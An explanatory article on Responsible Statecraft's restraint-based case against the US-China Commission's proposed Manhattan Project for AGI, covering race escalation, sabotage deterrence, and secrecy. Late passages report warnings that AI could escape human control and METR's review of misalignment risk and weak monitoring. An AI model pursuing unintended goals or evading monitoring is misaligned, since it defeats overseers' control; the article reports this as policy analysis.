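# Responsible Statecraft's case against a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence

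## The proposal and the magazine that opposed it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress but cannot make policy, urged Congress to fund a crash program to reach AGI before China does. The Commission modeled its proposal on the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

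The case against the proposal starts from restraint, a school of US foreign policy that favors diplomacy and a smaller military role abroad. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, publishes work from that school. In this view, a state race to AGI risks making conflict with China more likely, moving a technology of great public importance into secrecy, and wasting chances to cooperate.

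### What the Commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) followed six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, and all twelve commissioners voted for it. They voted on the report as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt about AGI. Still, they chose ten of their 32 recommendations as the most important and listed the AGI program first among those.

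They asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Their definition of AGI has two parts that aren't quite consistent. The first covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the ordinary meaning. The second adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match a competent professional in every field and still fall well short of the second part. Beating the best mathematician, surgeon and negotiator at their own work is close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

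The wording of the definition matters because it determines what counts as success. A program that aims at the first part could declare success much earlier than one that aims at the second, and a rival would have more to fear from the second. Commentators have not always distinguished the two. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, for instance, treats the recommendation as a step towards superintelligence, although the Commission used only the term AGI. That reading is fair, given the second part of the definition.

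The Commission proposed two specific measures. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and an unspecified amount of funding so it could sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, and a company deciding whether to build a very large data center wants a longer commitment.

The other measure was a "DX rating" for items in what the Commission called the AI ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the government move its own orders ahead of other customers'. The system has two ratings, DO and DX. Suppliers must put DO-rated orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones where necessary to meet delivery dates, and DX-rated orders ahead of both (Department of Defense, 2022). The great majority of the department's contracts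 are rated DO, and only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's summary of the rules, a US company must accept a rated order if it normally sells the item and can deliver on time.

Suppose a manufacturer of power transformers has an order from a private utility, a DO order for a naval base and a DX order for an AI data center. All three customers want delivery on the same date, and the manufacturer can finish only one transformer by then. The data center gets it and the other two wait. The rating doesn't increase the number of transformers, so giving an AI program DX status would delay some other military programs. All DX orders rank equally with one another, so applying the rating widely would make it less useful to each of them. The Secretary could apply it widely, because "ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment and electrical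 gear as well as the computers themselves.

The proposal is named after the Manhattan Project, but its design is rather commercial. Private companies would do the work under contract, and the recommendation does not require secrecy. The Washington Times (2024) nonetheless described the model as a "secret" wartime crash project, which is what the name brings to mind.

Further down the same list of recommendations as the AGI program, the Commission asked Congress to strengthen export controls and to have the president set up a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technologies. Together, the recommendations describe a plan to speed up development at home while slowing China down, and Beijing would presumably see them that way.

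### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, one of the twelve, gave the strategic argument on the day of publication. He told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics disputed the evidence for the second claim the same day. The argument depends heavily on that claim, because the first alone supports investing in AI but does not show that any other country is racing to build AGI.

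Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI and data-analysis tools to the US military. A large federal AI program would plausibly be good for Palantir's business. That is a reason to check his argument with some care, but it doesn't affect whether his historical claim about early movers is true.

The idea seems to have come from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken. He spoke of having "put this idea on the table" when he and the Commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, gave an interview to Axios (2025) the following February. Kuiken thought everyone was heading toward AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. Asked what the project would involve, he said it would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He said the space race, the Apollo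 program and the Manhattan Project had all worked that way.

Kuiken's comparison is sound as a point about procurement, since industrial contractors built much of the machinery for both the bomb and the moon landing. But Apollo and the Manhattan Project differed in almost every other way that matters to how a rival would react. Apollo was a civilian program with a public goal, and its success embarrassed the Soviet Union without making it less safe. The Manhattan Project was a secret military program to build a weapon. If Kuiken meant to compare only the contracting, the Commission could just as well have named its proposal after Apollo, but it chose the Manhattan Project.

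Some people who share the Commission's goal think that was a mistake. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called American leadership in AGI vital to the economy and national security, but preferred the Apollo program as a model because it drew on the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. So one can reject the Manhattan Project framing, which describes AGI as a decisive weapon that the US must build first through a crash state program, and still want the US to lead. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the analogy more broadly, arguing that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

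The Axios interviewer asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had this capability, and would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were risks the country would have to confront. Most of his answer was about who holds the technology, which is a different worry. It resolves the safety question only if whoever builds AGI can control it. If they can't, their nationality matters much less, and a race that leaves less time for testing increases the danger.

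Schriver was relaxed about regulation. He expected the new Trump administration to free companies to work quickly, but did not think it was completely opposed to rules. He said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

Both men thought that recent news supported them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released AI models that came close to the best American ones. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further along than anyone had thought. Some of this caution is prudent, but taken strictly, no evidence could weaken the argument, since a lack of signs of a Chinese crash program would only mean that the program might still come as a surprise. According to The Decoder, the Commission's own assessment was that the United States led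 the world in developing robust AI models.

### Where the idea came from

The Commission was not the first to put AGI and the Manhattan Project together. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness* that made the argument in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The computing power and efficiency behind AI models have grown at a steady pace, and if the trend continues, AGI by 2027 is plausible.
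2. AGI could do AI research itself, so that years of progress would fit into a year or less and superintelligence would follow quickly.
3. Superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage.
4. American AI companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep them from China.
5. The US government will therefore end up running a project of its own, probably by 2027 or 2028.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. If AGI arrives and further progress stays gradual, a lead of some months is worth having but is unlikely to decide who rules the world. The case for a crash program then looks more like the case for any other industrial policy. The Commission did not spell out either step in its recommendation, but its definition of AGI, as a system that beats the sharpest minds at every task, already assumes much of what they claim. Aschenbrenner also wanted far tighter security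 and more direct state control than the Commission's contracts imply. His essay came out five months before the report, but this does not show that the commissioners got the idea from him.

Others quickly took up the framing. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. Technology companies had been making the wider case about China for some time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that case through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It names the investor Marc Andreessen as one of the promoters, who cited the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation.

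The coalition was less solid than it looked. In March 2025 Schmidt co-authored a policy paper that warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. His co-authors included Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who had been one of the most vocal advocates of winning the race. Both men still wanted the United States to compete hard with China, but they had come to doubt that it could openly bid for dominance without provoking a dangerous response.

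### What became of the recommendation

When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in February 2025, commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill, and work on specific legislation was still to come. A month later, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), policymakers in Congress were considering the kind of push the Commission wanted, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project".

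In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs Wright's Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train AI models for science and use AI agents to run parts of their experiments.

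Genesis has something in common with the Commission's proposal, including a large role for private companies. But Genesis, as Trump launched it, is meant to use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, and acquiring AGI is not its stated goal. An executive order also cannot supply new money or new multiyear contracting authority, which only Congress can grant. Genesis is therefore not proof that Washington adopted the recommendation.

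The race rhetoric has, if anything, become stronger. In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, Elgan (2026) collected examples from around September 2026. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tied both prosperity and safety to winning. Elgan objects that AI advances spread across borders through open models, copying, the movement of researchers and theft, which makes a lead hard to keep. If that is right, the analogy is much weaker, because the early American monopoly on the bomb was what made the Manhattan Project seem worth imitating.

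### Responsible Statecraft and restraint

The Quincy Institute opened in 2019 and took its name from John Quincy Adams, who as secretary of state warned Americans against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy". Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, describes its outlook as "realism and restraint". In an essay welcoming readers to its redesigned site, the magazine argued that for decades leaders of both parties have fought costly wars on dubious grounds, worsened tensions between great powers, and preferred ultimatums and sanctions to bargaining. It presents itself as a platform for debate even where there is no consensus, and it publishes both staff and outside contributors, including journalists, academics and former officials, so an outside contributor's article does not necessarily represent the institute's position.

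Several of the Quincy Institute's published principles bear directly on a race to AGI. The institute holds that the United States should "seek to coexist with competitors" and need not seek military supremacy "in all places, at all costs, for all time". That is hard to reconcile with a program meant to get a decisive weapon before a rival does. The institute also wants foreign policy to come from broad public debate, with Congress doing its constitutional duty, rather than from the preferences of a narrow elite in Washington. A secret crash program would not meet that standard, though one that Congress debated and funded openly might. The institute regards peaceful cooperation as the essence of engagement with the world and wants Washington to welcome useful initiatives from other countries.

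Together, these principles suggest that AGI may be very powerful, but that treating it as the next atomic bomb would give China reason to respond in kind, weaken democratic control at home, and close off agreements that could make both countries safer. This is an inference, since neither the magazine's welcome essay nor the institute's statement mentions AI, and neither should be read as taking a detailed position on the Commission's proposal.

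When the magazine has written about technology companies and war, it has been suspicious of the companies' motives. The summary of Responsible Statecraft's *They aren't uniformed, but these US companies are fighting for Ukraine* (2026) describes Microsoft as joining other "ideologically-driven" technology companies in Ukraine's defense, and notes that some of them, including Palantir, are widening their profit margins in the process. The article is about Ukraine, not AGI, but the same suspicion would readily apply to a recommendation that offers AI companies long federal contracts and that a Palantir adviser helped promote.

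Support for restraint does not by itself decide whether to oppose an AGI program. Responsible Statecraft accepts in the same welcome essay that the United States needs a strong defense, and an AGI program would send no troops anywhere. Someone could oppose nearly every American war since 1991 and still want American companies to reach AGI first, believing that a technological lead is cheaper and less provocative than bases abroad. To answer this argument, an advocate of restraint has to show that the race is itself provocative, which depends on how China would interpret such a program and respond to it.

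## Whether declaring a race makes conflict more likely

Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, published before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, argues that countries racing at full speed to develop AI have no time to ask whether the race itself is creating dangers, as the nuclear arms race did. Most of the article concerns companies that use fear of China to fend off regulation. Meta, for example, spent more than $85 million on a campaign whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The author expects developers under this pressure to give too little weight to warnings about particular systems, including military ones.

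That argument is more about carelessness than war, and the article mentions neither AGI nor the Commission. Explaining how a careless race could lead to deliberate conflict requires a further argument, usually the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind.

Declaring a race to AGI could lead to conflict even if neither country wants a war. Suppose Washington announces that it will be first to a technology it describes as decisive. American officials may mean this defensively, because they fear that China will get there first, but Chinese officials can't see that motive. They see the money, the restrictions on chip exports and a name borrowed from the atomic bomb, and they conclude that the United States wants dominance. So they spend more on their own program or look for ways to stop the American one. American officials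 see either response as proof that China was racing all along, and Congress votes for more money.

Private companies make most of the breakthroughs in AI, and a scholar whom Responsible Statecraft quotes attributes the AI security dilemma to "commercial and market forces not under the positive control of states". A Manhattan Project could lower or raise the risk of conflict. A government that ran the race could in principle slow it down, which is hard to do with many competing firms. But while companies do the work for their own customers, Beijing can treat a new American model as a product. It would find that much harder if the model came from a crash state program.

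American officials had already given Beijing many signals to interpret. According to Transformer, members of the Biden administration grew worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Policy circles took up the view that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Singh (2026) points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum referred to "the AI arms race" in a sentence about replacing components, as if the race were an established fact.

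This makes the escalation argument harder to test. If Chinese officials had already decided that the United States was seeking dominance, they would learn little from one more declaration. They would learn more from a funded program than from a slogan, because a program costs money. The harsh language has also not ended contact between the two governments. Liu and Widder (2026) noted in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI again that November.

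### Was China already racing?

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. If he was right, the argument would be much weaker, because Washington can't start a race that is already under way, although it could still make it worse.

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's report for evidence supporting Helberg's claim on the day it was published. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in 793 pages and 344 endnotes, all in passages recommending an American race to build it. Nothing in the report showed that China was trying to do the same. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment.

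Lovely also found that the commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge read the text closely before all twelve commissioners approved it, though they have no bearing on China's intentions.

Lovely judged China's aims by the State Council's 2017 AI plan, the source of the much-quoted goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $190 billion in 2024 dollars) for the size of the AI industry. A commercial forecast put China's AI market in 2030 at $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion, so the target was only somewhat above the forecast for China. Lovely took it as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition. That seems right about 2017. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, and a target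 for industry size is little evidence of whether a government also wants AGI.

Lovely claimed only that the Commission had failed to show that China was racing, not that it wasn't. Obsolete offers the "missile gap" as a precedent. In the late 1950s, Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

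The comparison with the missile gap is more worrying because the gap, which began as a mistake, later became real. The Soviet Union built missiles very quickly during the 1960s, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental ones than the United States. Moscow had other reasons to build them, including its retreat over Cuba, so the American buildup was at most part of the cause. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because analysts could settle the argument by counting missiles in satellite photographs, whereas a government's intention to build AGI is much harder to observe.

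Other evidence comes from conversations with Chinese researchers and officials. In a reply to Lovely, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, summarized what Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcast host, had reported after meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one. The people he met assumed that if the Americans built something important, China could catch up within a few years and make more money from it. Gwern gave the account weight because Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. But the account is second-hand, comes from one traveler, and predates the excitement over DeepSeek in January 2025. Liu and Widder recount that Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that month that people were calling the company's new model AI's "Sputnik moment".

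Later accounts suggest that China competes hard in AI without organizing its policy around AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy, calls the supposed race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Even The National Interest's hawkish *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the lessons China has learned are to develop talent and fund research steadily. Those policies can make China strong in AI, but they don't amount to a crash program to build AGI.

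DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company was working towards superintelligence. Helberg's sentence was therefore partly true, if "China" means some of its leading firms. But the Commission's argument required it to be true of the Chinese state, because only a government effort would call for another government to respond with its own.

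Hsu denied that there was a race, but his description of Chinese science matters more for escalation. He called it cautious about daring leaps but excellent at large projects once the government sets a clear target. If he is right, China isn't running a crash program but could start one quickly, and an American declaration would help supply the target. China would have less room to respond if it were already doing all it could.

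### From rivalry to sabotage

China's other option is to stop the American program. That possibility is central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper in which Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warned against a Manhattan Project. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects.

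A state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence has to fear that the rival will either keep control of the system and use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either danger gives the trailing state a reason to intervene early, through spying, covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, military strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that large AI projects are so exposed to such interference that the threat is believable, and that no sensible government would make an open bid for dominance. They modeled the idea on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

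In this theory, declaring a race could provoke sabotage by raising China's estimate of the chance that an American program will bring lasting American dominance. Call that estimate *p*, and let *L* be the harm China would suffer from such dominance. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* what China would lose by attempting sabotage, including through retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *s* is one half. Then Beijing has a reason to act once *p* passes 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but if announcing a Manhattan Project raised *p* from 10 to 30 percent, it would give Beijing a reason to sabotage the program before the United States had trained a single new model.

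Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to make more AI chips at home, adopt AI in its armed forces and keep advanced chips from those who might misuse them, so they were not arguing for restraint in the Quincy Institute's sense. Hendrycks repeated the paper's warning that month in an Economist article, which the center lists under the heading *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025).

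There are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. Whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war is "hotly contested", according to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. It may be hard to know when to act because, unlike a missile launch, a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to a better chatbot. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or wait until it is too late to stop a dangerous one. Sabotage might also delay the target by only a few months, after which it would rebuild with better defenses and a strong motive to retaliate.

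An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, arguing that nuclear deterrence works because leaders regard war as the worst thing that could happen to them. In a winner-takes-all race to AGI, they might think defeat is worse than war, because it would end their sovereignty. The threat of destruction would then not deter racing or sabotage. In the arithmetic above, *L* has become so large that even a war is worth accepting. This holds only if governments believe that the winner takes everything, and declaring AGI the next atomic bomb encourages that belief.

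These objections lead to different conclusions about how reckless an American project would be. If sabotage would fail, China has less power to stop the project, which then looks less reckless than Hendrycks and his co-authors thought. It looks more reckless if sabotage would succeed at first and then lead to war. Nuclear deterrence held, but its history is only partly reassuring. AI Frontiers cites Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis escalating to nuclear war was between one in three and even.

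### If China would race anyway

One reply is that American restraint may change nothing. China has its own reasons to want powerful AI, and it can see the technology improving whether or not the United States declares a race. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that frightening demonstrations will convince governments that AI is a decisive military technology, and he expects the Chinese Communist Party to have taken notice by then. On this view, advances in AI would start the race anyway, and if the United States had held back to avoid provoking China, it would have given up its lead without preventing one.

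Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). Bauschard, who is otherwise critical, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. Even someone who rejects the race can hardly deny this, because a Chinese government with far better AI than anyone else's might well use it to coerce its neighbors, and a promise not to would offer little protection.

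But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A lead is in some particular ability, by some amount and for some length of time, and a slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination. Factories, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, it would be odd to assume the United States could still control it. Amodei warns in the same essay that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in an overwhelming American advantage. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it become a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

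The reply is a good argument against stopping AI development but a weaker one for a Manhattan Project. American companies were already building the most advanced models without such a project, and declining to launch one would not have required them to stop. The United States would give up only whatever extra speed the project could add. An article in Lawfare questions whether even that would be enough to win, arguing that because progress depends on huge investments in computing power, electricity and data, a Manhattan Project could fuel a race that the United States might lose.

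The United States has many options between stopping AGI development and racing at full speed. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a fairly hawkish Washington think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It advises Washington to compete with China and cooperate where it can, which doesn't require declaring a race. The remaining disagreement is about how much China's effort depends on American behavior. If it depends a lot, a highly public American program is self-defeating, and if it hardly depends at all, the program's drawbacks are mostly domestic. The Chinese record up to late 2026 fits the first possibility somewhat better, since Beijing had not made AGI its overriding aim. But we can't tell from that record what Beijing would do once it believed AGI was near.

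### What a short lead would buy

A country that won the race would still need a use for its lead. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, described the usual Washington view, which assumes the same rapid self-improvement as Aschenbrenner's argument. His interviewer compared AI to electricity and doubted that anyone had won the electricity race.

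Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, accepts nearly all of the racers' assumptions and asks "Then what?" Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Its success proves that AGI is possible, and others can copy or steal much of the method, so Xi declares a national emergency and China begins its own crash program. The United States could try to wreck that program by hacking or bombing it, but this would risk the war that the race was supposed to prevent. It could instead sell China access to the technology, or do nothing and have a year of very fast growth while China caught up, but China would still get AGI after a short delay.

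Gwern thinks the leaders of the original Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they could see that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival program. The reason for building the bomb had been to beat Hitler to it. They built it anyway, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test.

The risk of conflict depends largely on how long a lead would last. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that dominance requires a breakthrough the leader can defend, and that China follows too closely for either side to pull far ahead. A sudden run of AI self-improvement could change that. People who expect such a run therefore have the best answer to Gwern, but it would also give a rival the most reason to attack before it finished.

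Aschenbrenner's less warlike answer, given elsewhere in his essay, is that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and make its systems safe. Time for testing is probably the greatest benefit a lead could bring. But the United States would have to be willing to slow down while China caught up every month and after Congress had paid for a race.

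## What a secret, centralized program would cost

A government that gained a short lead and wanted to use it for safety would have to explain the delay to the public or make the decision in secret. Responsible Statecraft has long raised concerns about who influences such decisions. Its article on defense technology startups called Jacob Helberg "Silicon Valley's man in Washington" and described meetings he convened at which technology executives pitched policymakers on measures against China. The magazine also reported the charge that Helberg had a conflict of interest because he advised Palantir while sitting on a congressional China commission, which he strenuously denied. The complaint is about access, but a secret program would make it harder to settle because outsiders couldn't see what the meetings had produced.

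Chessen and Martell warned that "secretive, centralized AGI development would concentrate power in the hands of the few". Objections like theirs tend to combine three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that secrecy takes a program out of the control of Congress and the public, that it keeps outside scientists from finding safety faults, and that it makes a rival assume the worst.

The Commission asked for contracts and supply priority, not secrecy, so some of this criticism applies to the name "Manhattan Project" rather than the proposal. But officials who believed they were racing China to a decisive technology would be unlikely to publish their methods. The Pentagon already keeps part of its AI planning secret. According to Singh, the January 2026 memorandum that ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force was six pages long and had a classified annex.

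### Control by Congress and the public

The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and for most of the war Congress paid for it without knowing what it was. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington State, but dropped the matter when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to. War Department officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944 to secure more funding. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president and just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

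Congress would probably know more about a secret program today than it did about the Manhattan Project, because it now has committees that oversee classified work. Their members can question officials and cut budgets, but they can't tell voters what they learn or consult most outside experts about it. Secrecy would therefore weaken the public's control more than Congress's.

AI companies keep secrets too, so the alternative to a state program isn't fully open research. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, quote a former researcher who said that laboratories were cracking down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. Under a state program, Congress might learn more than it does now, even while everyone else learned less.

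Centralization would be a problem even if the program published everything. A single project would end the current arrangement, in which several companies compete to build the best models and no one person directs them all. Harris and Harris, who want the United States to prepare for such a project, concede that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for it. They propose safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. This is an odd model, since an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

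Chessen and Martell also argue that secrecy would destroy public trust, and that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Their example is nuclear power. They say it lost public trust because people associated it with the bomb and feared the invisible effects of radiation, even though by their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Those fears probably contributed, but high construction costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also hurt the industry, and France, which has nuclear weapons, gets most of its electricity from reactors. The example makes a similar loss of trust in AI plausible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

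Singh argues that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. If the program were secret, the public would also have to take its main justification on trust, the claim that China was close behind. Something similar happened with the missile gap. President Eisenhower had secret spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he did not publish them, and voters in 1960 kept hearing that it was real.

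The claim about control holds up well for the public. Whether it holds for Congress depends on how many members the government briefs, how early it briefs them, and whether they can stop the program if they object.

### Finding safety faults

Outside researchers can learn a fair amount about an AI model without the developer's help. If the developer sells access, they can test the model for dangerous abilities and try to get past its safeguards. If the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they can also study its internal workings. But without the developer's permission, they can't see how the model behaved during training, what the developer's monitoring caught or missed, or how capable the unreleased models are.

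Two reviews from late 2026 show how much private evidence can matter. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published the first on October 20. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

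The second review, on November 5, covered the speed of Anthropic's progress. METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check most of the evidence behind the estimate.

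These reviews count against at least the simple form of the claim that secrecy keeps outsiders from finding faults. METR, an outsider, saw material the public couldn't and published an unflattering verdict. It could do this because it was independent, had access, and was free to criticize.

A state program could in principle offer the same terms, but it would have no customers to reassure, and evaluators with security clearances would need the government's permission to publish. The program would also probably admit very few evaluators. If one misread the evidence, hardly anyone else could notice, whereas hundreds of researchers can catch a mistake about a public model.

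Secrecy can also hide faults from a project's own staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, compartmentalized it so that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described the effect at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, making a much smaller amount dangerous. The workers handling uranium solutions did not know what the material was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw that the plant's storage arrangements could set off a chain reaction. The army then had to let Feynman explain the physics to the plant's engineers so they could redesign the plant.

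People in the Manhattan Project already had the knowledge that later made Oak Ridge safe. An AGI program would run a similar risk if it kept its safety researchers away from the people training its models, even if it gave many inspectors security clearances.

### What China would assume

A modern project would be hard to hide. Harris and Harris think it might need a secure data center that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can see a building of that size, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. The United States also relies on Chinese companies for key data center components, and those companies would probably notice the orders. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to superintelligence, also says secrecy is likely impossible.

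But a project can be conspicuous and still keep its purpose secret. Oak Ridge grew to about 75,000 people during the war, and most of them did not know what they were making. A data center used to train AGI might look the same from orbit as one used to answer customers' questions. Chinese officials could know the building existed but have little idea how close the Americans were to success.

The wartime silence was also evidence of the bomb program. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

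Soviet intelligence had much better evidence than missing articles, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed it details of the plutonium bomb. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was a close copy of the American one. The Soviets learned the secret even though compartmentalization had kept it from most of Congress and most of the project's own workers.

Some of the project's scientists had expected secrecy to fail. In June 1945 a University of Chicago committee chaired by the physicist James Franck sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not avoid a nuclear arms race by keeping the basic science secret, because Soviet physicists already knew enough to retrace the American steps within a few years. The committee thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. It also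 said that a country that built such a weapon in secret and then used it without warning would find it hard to win trust for international control. The committee wanted a demonstration in front of foreign witnesses before any attack on Japan.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy couldn't prevent a nuclear arms race, and that secrecy followed by a surprise attack would ruin the best chance of an international agreement. This is not quite the claim that secrecy causes arms races. The government's scientific advisers saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. The public could not read the report until 1946. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues, as a lesson for AI, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The Chicago committee that wrote the Franck Report is a discouraging example. Its members were right about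 the arms race, but because their work was secret, they could make their case only to officials, who did not take their advice.

The Soviet record only modestly supports the claim that secrecy makes a rival assume the worst. Stalin knew much about the American project from his spies, and he turned a small Soviet effort into a crash program after Hiroshima, when the weapon was no longer secret. He was alarmed by the bomb itself and by who had it. By the same reasoning, China would not relax if Washington published full details of a program designed to dominate it. Responsible Statecraft has criticized Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, for his publicly stated views on intimidating adversaries like China, and predicted that following his advice would most likely produce a "staggeringly costly arms race".

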